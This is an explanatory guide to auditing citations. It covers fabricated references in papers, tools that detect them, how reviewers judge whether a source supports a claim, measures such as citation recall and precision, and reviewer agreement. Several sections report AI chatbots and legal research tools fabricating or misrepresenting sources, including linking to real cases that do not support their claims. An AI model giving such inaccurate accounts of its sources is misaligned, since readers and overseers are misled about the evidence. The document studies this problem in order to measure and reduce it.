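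The trend is clearer than the total. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Of the 2,810 affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. But reviews have longer reference lists, so a reference in a review may be no more likely to be fabricated than one in another paper.

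The rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with chatbots would have started to appear in print. The audit couldn't establish the cause, and Topaz and colleagues also mention paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) and changes in which journals the archive includes as possible causes. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit (Columbia Nursing, *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, 2026), so other authors could still copy the fake references.

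### Why the estimates differ

Zhao and colleagues estimated the total number of fabricated references without deciding which individual ones were fabricated. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, drawn from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. Their software matched 95.1% of titles with database records. It then removed non-academic sources, repaired badly extracted titles and searched Google Scholar for the rest.

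Some references had no match even before chatbots existed, because of typing errors and gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the rate before 2023 as a baseline and attributed only the excess to AI. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. Assuming that the trend continued to December, they estimated that the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

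This method avoids attributing ordinary mistakes to AI, as long as those mistakes stayed about as common as before. If they became more common for other reasons, the estimate is too high. The software also likely missed some fabricated references, which would lower the estimate. It accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fabricated reference that had already spread would have passed.

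| Audit | What it covered | How it reached its count | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers, only references with a PubMed identifier | Automated check with an estimated precision of 91% | 0.2% of papers |
| *GhostCite* | Eight conferences on AI and computer security | Program flagged references and people checked every flag | 1.6% of papers, including those with wrong details only |
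| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 publications from five large publishers | Program ranked publications and people checked the top 100 | 1.6% of publications |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three preprint archives and a sample of PubMed Central | Unmatched titles in excess of the rate before 2023 | 0.2 to 1.9% of references, by August |

The last row can't be compared directly with the others because it counts references instead of papers. But Topaz's team and Zhao's both studied PubMed Central, so their results can be put on the same scale. The papers in Zhao's sample had about 51 references each, so 0.27% of references is roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the rate Topaz's team found at the end of 2025, which was 51 per 10,000 papers.

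The references that Topaz's team excluded could account for most of the difference. Both results could be right if a little over 1% of the excluded references were fabricated, which is plausible because fabricated references should be concentrated among them. Topaz's figure is better evidence that particular references are false. Zhao's is probably closer to the full scale of the problem, though it depends more on assumptions.

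A baseline is needed because an untraceable reference is not proof that the author used AI. *GhostCite* found invalid references in 0.76% to 0.98% of conference papers each year from 2020 to 2024, before the rise to 1.61% in 2025. One reference in a 2022 paper was untraceable, and the researchers confirmed that the conference it named had never published such a work. The audit may have missed many invalid references, because its program accepted any title at least 90% similar to a real one. The researchers checked 400 of the accepted references and found no errors, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, which would be more than 16,000 of the 2.2 million references.

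Naddaf and Quill extrapolated from their 65 publications to an estimate of more than 110,000 worldwide in 2025. That estimate is also likely to be low for the publishers they sampled, because the program flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand.

None of these audits covers papers published after February 2026, so they can't show whether newer models have reduced the problem. By November, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past".

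### How well automated tools do

To test a checking program, researchers need references that people have already confirmed as genuine or false. Shi and colleagues assembled two such sets. One has 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 false ones, which they made by altering the title, the authors or other details of real references. The other has 2,889 genuine references and 467 false ones found in actual papers and scholarly records. A program gathered evidence for each reference, and at least two of the researchers independently judged whether the reference was genuine, searching databases and publishers' websites. They discussed disagreements, dropped any reference on which they couldn't agree, and later rechecked a random subset.

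They then ran their own program, CiteAudit, against general-purpose models and GPTZero, a commercial checking service:

| Tool | False references caught (altered set) | Genuine references rejected (altered set) | False references caught (found set) | Genuine references rejected (found set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
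| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |

GPT-5.2 rejected no genuine references in the first set but nearly half of those in the second, where references were messier and often incomplete. A test on tidy references can therefore make a tool look much safer than it is. Shi and colleagues also found that general-purpose models didn't reliably search the web even when told to. In *GhostCite*, 13 models judged 100 references of known status and averaged 38% correct, which is worse than guessing. These models are at least about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

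CiteAudit performed about as well as GPT-5.2 on the altered set and did best by a wide margin on the found set. But CiteAudit's developers designed the test, and dropping the references they couldn't agree on made it easier. They also label a reference to a real work as false if it lists the wrong authors, so the 95% isn't a detection rate for fabricated references alone.

Such a tool is more useful when false references are common. In the found set, where about one reference in seven was false, three-quarters of CiteAudit's flags were correct. At the rate in Topaz's audit, one in 24,000, the same program would reject more than 1,200 genuine references for each fabricated one. It could narrow down which references to check in a batch of error-prone AI answers, but people would still have to confirm its flags before reporting a rate of false references.

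### Real works cited for the wrong claims

Zhao and colleagues describe invented titles as the easiest citation errors to detect. They think it is more common, and harder to detect, for an author to cite a real work for a claim it doesn't make. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, criticized Topaz's audit on similar grounds, telling Retraction Watch that fabricated references are "low-hanging fruit".

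Okafor and Lind's study of Eastmere, for example, would pass every step of the existence check, but a reviewer would have to read it to discover that it contains nothing about electricity.

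## Judging whether the source supports the claim

After confirming that a source exists, a reviewer has to read it and decide whether it supports the claim. Rashkin and colleagues at Google wrote a protocol for this called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The reviewer answers two yes-or-no questions: whether the statement can be understood without the source, and whether the source supports all of it.

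### Two questions in a fixed order

The reviewer first sees only the statement and any conversation that came before it, and answers whether they understand the whole statement. If any part is unclear, they answer no and the review of that statement ends. If they answer yes, they see the source and judge whether it supports everything in the statement. To decide, they put "according to the document" in front of the statement and consider whether the resulting sentence is accurate.

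Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial to keeping annotators strict when judging whether an answer could be understood on its own. Suppose an answer about Eastmere contains the sentence "She ran it for five years", and nothing before it mentions a woman. A reviewer who can't see the source can't tell who ran what, and marks the sentence as unclear. With a town history open that describes Ada Quill's five years in charge of the tree planting, the same reviewer would probably assume the sentence was about Quill and pass it, even though people who see only the answer couldn't know that. Rashkin and colleagues attribute this leniency to a habit of conversation, in which listeners work out what a speaker must have meant.

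Hiding the source also makes the reviewer decide what the claim means before seeing the evidence. The claim that Eastmere's planted streets are 2 °C cooler covers all of them. A reviewer who had just read Okafor and Lind's study might take it to mean only streets with mature trees, and mark it as supported.

The second question is strict. In one training example, an answer fails because it says the New York subway opened in "late 1904", while the source gives only the year. An answer also fails if its wording misleads the reader or leaves out important context. Reviewers are instructed to ask whether the source's author would agree with the interpretation, a test taken from the ethics handbook of NPR, the American public broadcaster. Reviewers ignore relevance, so a statement that doesn't address the user's question can still pass.

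Reviewers can also set an item aside if the text is garbled, if the source is too fragmentary to show what it is about, or if judging the item takes expert knowledge. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' tests, reviewers set aside up to 8.5% of a system's outputs. The resulting rate covers only the remaining items, which will tend to be less technical. A team that checks medical or legal answers therefore needs experts to judge the difficult items.

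Rashkin and colleagues tested whether the protocol could detect a difference that should be large. They had small language models answer questions with or without the relevant document. Among the understandable answers, 87 to 88% passed when the model had the document, compared with 22 to 25% when it didn't.

### Inference, arithmetic and missing context

Sources rarely use the same words as the answer, so reviewers have to decide how much inference to allow. Under AIS, they accept anything a reader can infer directly from the text without further assumptions. For example, a table that lists 87,814 Albanians, 624 Serbs and 361 Roma in the municipality of Gjilan supports the claim that Albanians are the largest group there, although those words don't appear in the table.

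A harder example is the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, which add up to 558. But the reviewer also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and to assume that the claim refers to the versions shown in cinemas. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a difficult case because such background knowledge varies from person to person.

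Names also cause disagreement. One answer described an award won by Ann Veneman, but the source referred only to "she" and "Veneman", and three of five annotators rejected the claim. In a similar case about John Mayer, annotators accepted the claim, but two of the researchers, acting as experts, rejected it. Rashkin and colleagues concluded that the instructions needed a rule about when a surname is enough. Most such claims are probably about the right person, so a strict rule would reject many correct ones, but it would also catch answers that merge two people with the same name.

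A workable rule is that reviewers may calculate from numbers and dates in the source but must write down any outside fact they rely on. If another reviewer might not know or accept that fact, the claim needs a second source. Under this rule, the trilogy claim would need a second source confirming which films and versions it covers.

The part of the source that a reviewer reads can also lack context. Suppose the abstract of Okafor and Lind's study reports that planted streets were 2 °C cooler, and only the methods section explains that they measured streets with mature trees. A reviewer who stops at the abstract will record full support, although the study as a whole only partly supports the claim. Reviewers can avoid this error by also reading how the study obtained its result.

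### Full, partial and no support

AIS gives a yes or a no. Liu and colleagues, in their 2023 audit of AI search engines, kept that verdict for each statement but also graded each citation attached to it:

- Full support: the source backs all of the information in the claim.
- Partial support: the source backs some of the information, and the rest is missing from it or conflicts with it.
- No support: the source backs none of the claim, because it is irrelevant or contradicts the claim.

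If a claim has several citations, the reviewer also decides whether the sources together fully support it, as if they were a single page.

These grades don't distinguish a source that doesn't address the claim from one that contradicts it. A contradiction is usually worse for the reader, so it makes sense to record it separately, as the annotators in *Verifying the Verifiers* did.

Liu and colleagues also asked annotators to copy out the fewest sentences that justified a verdict of full or partial support. The annotators could do this for 99.5% of the statements with such support, and the exceptions included support from an image. A verdict of full support with no passage beside it is therefore worth rechecking.

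### Citation recall, precision and F1

Two measures summarise the verdicts. Citation recall is about the claims, and citation precision is about the citations:

Citation recall = fully supported claims ÷ claims that need a source

Citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

N is the total number of citations, F is the number that fully support their claim, and P is the number of partially supporting citations that count. A partially supporting citation counts only if the claim's sources fully support the claim together and none does so alone. Without this rule, an answer would score lower for combining evidence from two sources.

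Suppose a longer answer about Eastmere makes five claims, one of them a comparison with the neighbouring town of Westmere (also invented):

| Claim | Cited source | Support from that source | Full support from all cited sources together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmere planted 4,000 street trees between 2010 and 2015 | Eastmere's register, which gives the figure | Full | Yes |
| | A town history, which gives the years but no number | Partial | |
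| Eastmere planted more street trees than Westmere in those years | Eastmere's register, which gives 4,000 | Partial | Yes |
| | Westmere's register, which gives 3,600 | Partial | |
| Planted streets are 2 °C cooler on summer afternoons | Okafor and Lind, who found this only on streets with mature trees | Partial | No |
| Households use less electricity | Okafor and Lind, who have nothing on electricity | None | No |
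| Most residents want more trees | None | | No |

Two of the five claims have full support, so citation recall is 40%. Citation precision is 50%, because three of the six citations count. Eastmere's register counts for the first claim because it fully supports it, and the two registers count for the comparison because each supplies half of it. The town history doesn't count, because the register supports the first claim without it. The study doesn't count, because it supports only part of the temperature claim and no other citation supports the rest.

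An answer can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it cited every page on the web after each sentence, it would have high recall but very low precision. If it made ten claims and gave one good citation for one of them, it would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. Citation F1 combines the two measures in a way that stays close to the lower one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

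The Eastmere answer has an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 44%. The answer with one good citation has an F1 of 18%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 55%. F1 doesn't show whether the problem is missing citations or bad ones, so a team should report precision and recall along with it.

Researchers use similar names for measures with different rules. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines citation accuracy as the share of citations whose source supports the statement, and makes no allowance for sources that support it only in combination. By that rule, one of the six Eastmere citations is accurate (17%). In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a method for training AI research agents, an automated judge accepts a citation if the passage supports some of the statement's key points. By that rule, the same verdicts on the sources give a precision of five out of six (83%).

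Recall can shift for the same reason. Liu and colleagues followed the strict rule described earlier, so even the statement that the sky is blue needed a source. *DEEPRUBRIC* exempts transitions, introductory phrases and summaries that follow cited claims from this requirement. A system could appear to improve from one study to the next only because the later study used a looser rule.

### What the 2023 audit found

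Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines in February and March 2023. The queries included past Google searches, fresh questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. They recruited 34 reviewers on a crowdsourcing site after a qualifying test with individual feedback. The reviewers also rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 without seeing its citations.

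| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 70.9% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 70.6% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 18.9% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 57.6% | 4.50 |

Average recall was 44% on the Oxford essay questions and 66% on searches that a single Wikipedia paragraph could answer.

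The best-known finding is that engines with better-liked answers tended to have worse citations. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between helpfulness and precision, and −0.53 between helpfulness and recall, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Both figures match the correlations calculated from the four averages in the table, and four points are very little evidence. The correlation for recall is negative only because of YouChat. Among the other three engines, the ones with higher recall were also rated more helpful. The averages also don't show whether people preferred the worse-supported answers from any one engine.

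Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that the pattern arose because some engines copied sentences from web pages. The source nearly always supports copied text, but that text may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased two pages about biological evolution, and both pages fully supported the statements that cited them. YouChat discussed society fluently but cited nothing. Bing Chat's answer would score far higher on recall and precision, although it hardly addressed the question.

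### More recent measurements

Later studies cover newer systems, but the two largest relied mainly on automated judges. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a program called SourceCheckup and applied it to seven models' answers to 800 medical questions, about 58,000 statement-source pairs. Doctors independently assessed the support for statements to validate the results. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one statement without full support.

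Those last two figures suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some answers. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, about half of all answers would contain at least one unsupported statement even if each answer had only two statements. Real medical answers are presumably longer, so a good share must have had almost no unsupported statements while others had many.

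Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine search and research products in August 2025. An automated judge (GPT-5 by default) made about 80,000 decisions about whether a source supported a statement. Two people checked 100 of these tasks, and their verdicts correlated with the judge's at 0.62, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. They count a statement as unsupported if none of the sources listed with the answer supports it, whether or not the answer cites them at that point.

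By this measure, 12.5% of relevant statements from GPT-5's deep research mode (which searches at length and writes long reports) were unsupported, compared with 53.6% for Gemini's equivalent and 97.5% for Perplexity's. Citation accuracy was 79.1% for GPT-5 and 58.0% for Perplexity. For Gemini it was either 50.3% or 40.3%, since the study's table and text disagree.

The Perplexity figures are hard to reconcile. Its answers averaged 30 statements and about six citations, of which three or four were accurate, yet 97.5% of its relevant statements were judged unsupported. For both to be true, nearly all the accurate citations would have to be on statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The classification may be at fault rather than Perplexity. GPT-5's good result also needs some caution, because a GPT-5 judge may be lenient towards GPT-5's own writing.

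*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three AI tools for legal research with 202 questions, and people judged every answer. They marked an answer as incorrect if it contained any false information. If the answer was correct, they checked its citations, and called it "misgrounded" if a cited source didn't support a key point or didn't apply. They counted both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had the highest rate. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers both correct and properly sourced.

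One company advertised "hallucination-free" citations, in the sense that they linked to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. When they asked Lexis+ AI about the opinions of a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it linked to a real case by a different judge.

| Study | Who judged support | What counts as a failure | Result |
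|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 34 trained crowd workers | A sentence without full support from its citations | 48.5% of sentences |
| Wu and colleagues | A program, with independent checks by doctors | An answer without full support from its sources | 50 to 90% of answers |
| Venkit and colleagues | An automated judge, with 100 tasks checked by people | A relevant statement that no listed source supports | 12.5 to 97.5% of statements, for deep research modes |
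| Magesh and colleagues | The researchers, by hand | An answer that is false or cites a source that doesn't support it | 17 to 33% of answers |

The figures in the last column don't show a trend because they measure different things. The 17% for legal tools is a share of whole answers, which usually gives a higher rate than a share of statements. But Magesh and colleagues also treat a correct answer without citations as incomplete rather than hallucinated, while citation recall counts every uncited claim as a failure.

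All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier. Amani and colleagues report newer results, on models such as GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they used an automated judge. The human-judged figures are therefore a poor guide to how often the best current models misreport their sources, and a team that needs that rate will have to check its own sample.

Fact-checkers shouldn't assume that a correct answer has good citations. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 matched or beat senior trainees on a 2024 exam for orthopaedic surgeons, but that one-third of the references it gave were fabricated or misrepresented. This happened even when both the answer and the reasoning were sound.

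### How often people misreport their sources

In the review of the medical literature mentioned in the first section, human authors misreported a total of 25.4% of citations, almost the same as the 25.5% that failed in Liu and colleagues' audit.

The match is probably a coincidence, since the two figures use different definitions and cover very different kinds of writing. The human data also include no equivalent of citation recall, on which the search engines did much worse. Still, the comparison shows that a team shouldn't expect an error rate of zero even from specialists. The review's figure for serious misreporting, 11.9%, may be the more useful benchmark, because many small misquotations wouldn't change what a reader believes or does.

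Other human writing scores lower on a strict test. Rashkin and colleagues applied AIS to summary points that journalists had written for their own news articles. The articles fully supported only 54% of the understandable summaries. One summary described the football club Blackpool as bottom of its league, which the article never mentioned, perhaps because the journalist assumed that sports readers already knew. Nobody had told these writers to include only what was in the article, so the 54% figure is weak evidence of how carefully people cite when they are trying to.

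### Sources that are difficult to judge

A single passage can show that a source supports a claim, but a reviewer can only conclude that it doesn't after checking everywhere the evidence might be. In a 300-page report, that includes tables, footnotes and appendices. The reviewer can start by searching for the claim's numbers and names, then try synonyms, since the report may use "power consumption" where the answer uses "electricity". If the reviewer runs out of time, the honest verdict is "not found", with a note of which parts they searched so that a second reviewer can continue from there.

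**Paywalls and dead links.** Liu and colleagues gave reviewers a separate option for pages they couldn't open. Venkit and colleagues couldn't retrieve about 15% of links and excluded those sources, reasoning that users probably couldn't read them either. That is reasonable for a deleted blog, but less so for a journal that the user's hospital or university subscribes to. Excluding paywalled journals also biases the results towards free web pages.

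A team can show how much unread sources could affect the support rate by giving a range. Suppose an answer set has 1,000 citations, reviewers can't open 150 of the sources, and 680 of the other 850 support their claims. The support rate among readable sources is 80%. The rate for all 1,000 citations is 68% if none of the unread sources supports its claim and 83% if all of them do.

A web page may change after the model retrieves it and no longer support the claim when the reviewer opens it. The best protection is to save a copy of every cited page when collecting the answers. If no copy was saved, the reviewer can look in the Wayback Machine for one from about the date the answer was generated. If there isn't one, the reviewer should record that the current page doesn't support the claim and that the earlier version couldn't be checked.

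**Sources that disagree.** Suppose an answer says "According to the register, Eastmere planted 4,000 trees" and cites both the register and a later audit that gives 3,400. That accurately reports the register, and a reviewer who read only the register would record full support, but the answer doesn't mention that its sources disagree. Liu and colleagues let reviewers mark that the citations contradict each other, or that one source both supports and refutes the statement. Such cases are best kept out of the fully supported group. Reporting both numbers would have avoided the problem.

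### Whether source quality belongs in the verdict

The remaining hard case is an answer that faithfully reports a weak source. Rashkin and colleagues tell reviewers to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy. They consider that question important but leave it to a separate task. Separate verdicts distinguish a model that misreports good sources from one that accurately reports bad ones, and these problems need different repairs. A narrow question is also easier for people without specialist training to answer.

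Magesh and colleagues take the opposite view for legal research, calling an answer misgrounded if it cites a case from the wrong jurisdiction, even when it describes the case correctly. In one of their examples, Lexis+ AI gave the legal standard for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool linked to a different case that described the old standard and that no court had overturned. A reviewer who compared only the words might have found full support for an answer that would have misled a lawyer about the current law.

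Part of this disagreement is about what the claim means. An answer to a legal question is usually a claim about current law, and an overruled case is good evidence of what the law used to be but no evidence of what it is now. A reviewer who writes out the full claim, with the date and jurisdiction, can therefore reject the citation under the narrow rule too. The same applies to a claim about current medical treatment that cites a withdrawn guideline.

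A source can state exactly what the answer attributes to it and still be weak evidence, as with a small, badly designed trial. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, which deals with health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. The last depends on factors such as the study's design, its age and which patients it covered. Many users lack the time or knowledge to assess these, which is a strong reason for reviewers to do it.

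Recording two marks seems better than choosing between these views. The reviewer grades support as usual, then notes whether the source is suitable for this kind of claim and why. The team can report the support rate alone when comparing models, and require both marks before releasing medical or legal answers. The second mark costs more because often only a specialist can tell whether a case is still good law or a trial was sound. Reviewers without that training can still note the type of source, its date and any retraction.

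A claim can receive both marks and still be false. Eastmere's register is an official record on the right subject, so most reviewers would call it suitable. But the register counts some trees twice, so its figure of 4,000 is false. The true figure is 3,400, which is fewer than Westmere's 3,600, so the claim that Eastmere planted more than Westmere is also false.

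## How reliable reviewers are and how long checking takes

Two reviewers can follow the same instructions, read the same source and still disagree about whether it supports a claim. These disagreements are the easiest evidence to collect about reviewers' reliability, because collecting them doesn't require knowing who is right.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Suppose Ana and Ben check the same 100 claims and flag those that lack full support:

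| | Ben passes | Ben flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana passes | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Ana flags | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 claims, so raw agreement is 92%. But two people who each flagged six claims at random would agree almost as often. Both would pass a given claim with probability 0.94 × 0.94 and both would flag it with probability 0.06 × 0.06, which adds up to 88.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far reviewers get beyond this chance level:

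kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For Ana and Ben, kappa is (0.920 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

If half the claims had been faulty, and Ana and Ben had both passed 46, both flagged 46 and split on eight, raw agreement would still be 92% but kappa would be 0.84. When errors are rare, reviewers can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. The low kappa in the first table still reflects a real disagreement, because Ana and Ben flagged ten claims between them but agreed on only two of those. That should worry a team that wants to find errors. Reporting only "92% agreement" would hide it, so it's best to publish the whole table.

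Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For Ana and Ben, alpha is also 0.29. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of reviewers, allows for missing verdicts, and can count "full" against "none" as a bigger disagreement than "full" against "partial". Under a common rule of thumb, an alpha of 0.8 or more is high enough to accept conclusions, while an alpha between 0.67 and 0.8 supports only tentative ones.

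Amatya and colleagues' study has an example of this paradox. Two of its researchers labelled the same claims and agreed on 84% of verdicts about relevance and 82% of verdicts about whether Wikipedia supported the claim. Yet kappa was lower for relevance (0.54) than for Wikipedia support (0.64). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 66% agreement on relevance and 50% on support.

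Raw agreement between reviewers is hard to interpret without the error rate. In Liu and colleagues' 2023 audit of search engines, three people judged each of 250 randomly chosen answers, and pairs of them agreed more than 82% of the time on every kind of judgment. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0.64 for 82% agreement if half the items are faulty, but zero if only one in ten is. About half of the sentences in the audit lacked full support, so agreement on sentences was probably well above chance.

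### How often trained reviewers agree

Rashkin and colleagues tested their support protocol with nine full-time annotators, who usually gave five separate judgments on each item. Two of the researchers then acted as experts on 50 examples from each of two tasks, first judging alone and then agreeing on a verdict. The figures below are for the question of whether the source supports the text:

| Task | Raw agreement between reviewers | Alpha between reviewers | Raw agreement with experts | Alpha against experts |
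|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | 89% | 0.69 | 86% | 0.61 |
| Answers to questions in a conversation | 89% | 0.76 | 78% | 0.54 |
| Chat replies based on Wikipedia | 88% | 0.79 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Descriptions of tables | 92% | 0.74 | Not tested | Not tested |

The chat replies have the lowest raw agreement and the highest alpha, probably because their verdicts were the most mixed. The share of replies with full support ranged from 16% to 92%, depending on who or what wrote them, whereas most of the summaries passed.

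On both tasks with an expert comparison, the annotators agreed with each other more than with the experts. So a high alpha shows that reviewers apply the instructions in the same way, but not necessarily as intended. The gap was much wider when judging whether a summary can be understood on its own. The annotators matched the experts only 60% of the time on this question, with an alpha of −0.04, which is no better than chance. One summary they accepted began "in fact, it's an advert from cosmetics giant revlon", with no earlier mention of what "it" was.

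Amatya and colleagues' audit, from October 2026, found lower agreement even though both annotators were researchers. They judged 300 claims, each against up to ten web search results, and agreed on 78% of verdicts about support, with a kappa of 0.50. Rare errors can't explain that kappa, since chance agreement was only about 56%. The evidence was messier than a single assigned document, and some of it was cut off or concerned another person with the same name. The researchers also balanced the sample between claims an automated judge had accepted and claims it had rejected, which probably brought in more borderline cases than a random sample would.

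Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.83 on a more mechanical task in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026). Both had master's degrees in computer science, and they audited the records of 20 runs by AI research agents. Much of the work was comparing a program's output with the record it came from, for example to see whether the program had dropped a citation or split a statement badly. This leaves less room for interpretation than deciding what a source implies, so the result isn't a good reason to expect a kappa of 0.83 on support verdicts.

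### Carelessness and ambiguity

You can't tell from a low coefficient whether the reviewers were careless or the claims were unclear. Suppose the number of trees planted in Eastmere appears in a table on page 40 of a report. A reviewer who overlooks the table and marks the claim unsupported has made a mistake, and will correct it once someone points to the page. Now suppose an answer says the planting programme finished a year early, and the source says all but forty trees were planted a year ahead of schedule. Reviewers may disagree about whether this counts as "finished", and may still disagree after rereading the source.

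Both kinds of disagreement occur in practice. Amatya and colleagues checked one annotator's labels against the written rules and found blanks and labels that broke a rule. The annotator corrected the ones they agreed were wrong. Rashkin and colleagues traced most disagreements between annotators and experts to vague wording in the source or the text. In those cases, the experts tended to be stricter than the annotators. A team that replaced its experts with trained annotators halfway through a project could therefore measure a lower error rate even if the answers hadn't changed.

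To tell slips from ambiguity, a team can send each disputed claim back to both reviewers, along with the passages they relied on, and ask for their reasons. If one reviewer immediately changes their mind, the disagreement was a slip. If neither does, the claim or the instructions are ambiguous. Slower work or more re-checking can reduce slips but won't resolve ambiguity, which needs a new rule or a verdict for unclear cases. For example, Rashkin and colleagues let their experts mark "either option acceptable", and Amatya and colleagues gave annotators the option "cannot tell from evidence".

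The agreement coefficient to report is the one from before discussion, because discussion can settle almost any disagreement. Zhan and colleagues' annotators discussed their differences until their agreement rose from 0.83 to 1.0. This produced one agreed set of labels, but 0.83 better indicates how closely two new annotators would agree.

### Training and checking reviewers

Rashkin and colleagues trained their annotators in stages. In a pilot of 50 to 100 items, annotators had to explain every verdict in writing. The researchers looked for common mistakes in the explanations, gave the annotators feedback and rewrote the instructions. They then checked part of the next round for persistent mistakes, while the annotators collected cases they found hard to judge. The researchers ruled on those cases and added the recurring ones to the guidelines.

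Written reasons are useful because two reviewers can reach the same verdict even when one of them is applying the wrong rule, but writing them takes time. Annotators spent an average of 375 seconds on each conversational answer in the pilot and 137 seconds once they no longer had to write reasons, though some of the speedup came from practice. It therefore makes sense to require reasons during training and afterwards only for difficult verdicts.

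Liu and colleagues relied more on selection. In their qualifying test, candidates read the guidelines and judged five answers, and only those who did well could take part. Practice also seems to matter, since Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators agreed much more by the end of their practice rounds.

After training reviewers, a team can measure their accuracy by hiding claims with known answers among the real ones. *DeepFact* (2026) did this with experts checking AI-written research reports. A quarter of the claims in each batch had known answers, and four out of five of those were faulty. The researchers created the faulty claims by altering sentences from the reports to imitate realistic errors, such as a citation to the wrong source, a misreading of the evidence or a conclusion that ignored a qualification. They confirmed every planted error by hand.

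Planted errors show how often reviewers miss something that is definitely wrong, which agreement rates can't show. But an invented error may be easier or harder to spot than a real one. The test could also overstate how vigilant reviewers usually are. In a design like *DeepFact*'s, planted errors make up a fifth of what reviewers see, and people who come across errors that often may check more carefully than they would in a batch where one claim in 50 is wrong.

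Another method is to re-check a sample of finished work. A project lead on Rashkin and colleagues' annotation team did this for all their tasks:

| Task | Judgments | Share re-checked | Share the lead approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational answers | 5,783 | 4% | 99% |
| Summaries | 3,766 | 7% | 98% |
| Descriptions of tables | 7,242 | 26% | 96% |

The task with the largest re-checked sample had the lowest quality. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that its 96% is the most representative of the three figures, unless the tasks differed in difficulty. They may be right, but three tasks are too few to establish a pattern. A small random sample gives a less certain figure, which is as likely to be too low as too high. For instance, the lead approved only 67% of the first batch of summaries, based on about five judgments.

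A bigger concern is that a re-checker from the same team probably shares its reading of the rules, and so approves verdicts that an outsider would question. The lead approved 99% of judgments on conversational answers, but the experts agreed with individual annotators only 78% of the time on one of the two sets of these answers. A re-check should therefore include some items that an outsider judges without seeing the original verdict.

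Many teams re-check only the errors that reviewers report. In the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed chatbot answers about the news, and project teams then re-checked every significant issue the journalists had flagged. This catches false alarms but misses errors that the first reviewer overlooked, so it tends to lower the reported error rate even if the rate was not too high to begin with.

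### Why reviewers miss errors

Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. The German international broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which took part in the EBU and BBC study, reported that the chatbots' clear style "can lull you into a false sense of security or trust". Its journalists noticed wrong facts and missing nuance only when they looked more closely. Readers usually judge a text partly by how well it is written. Good writing is a reasonable sign that a human author took care, but language models write fluently whether or not the content is right.

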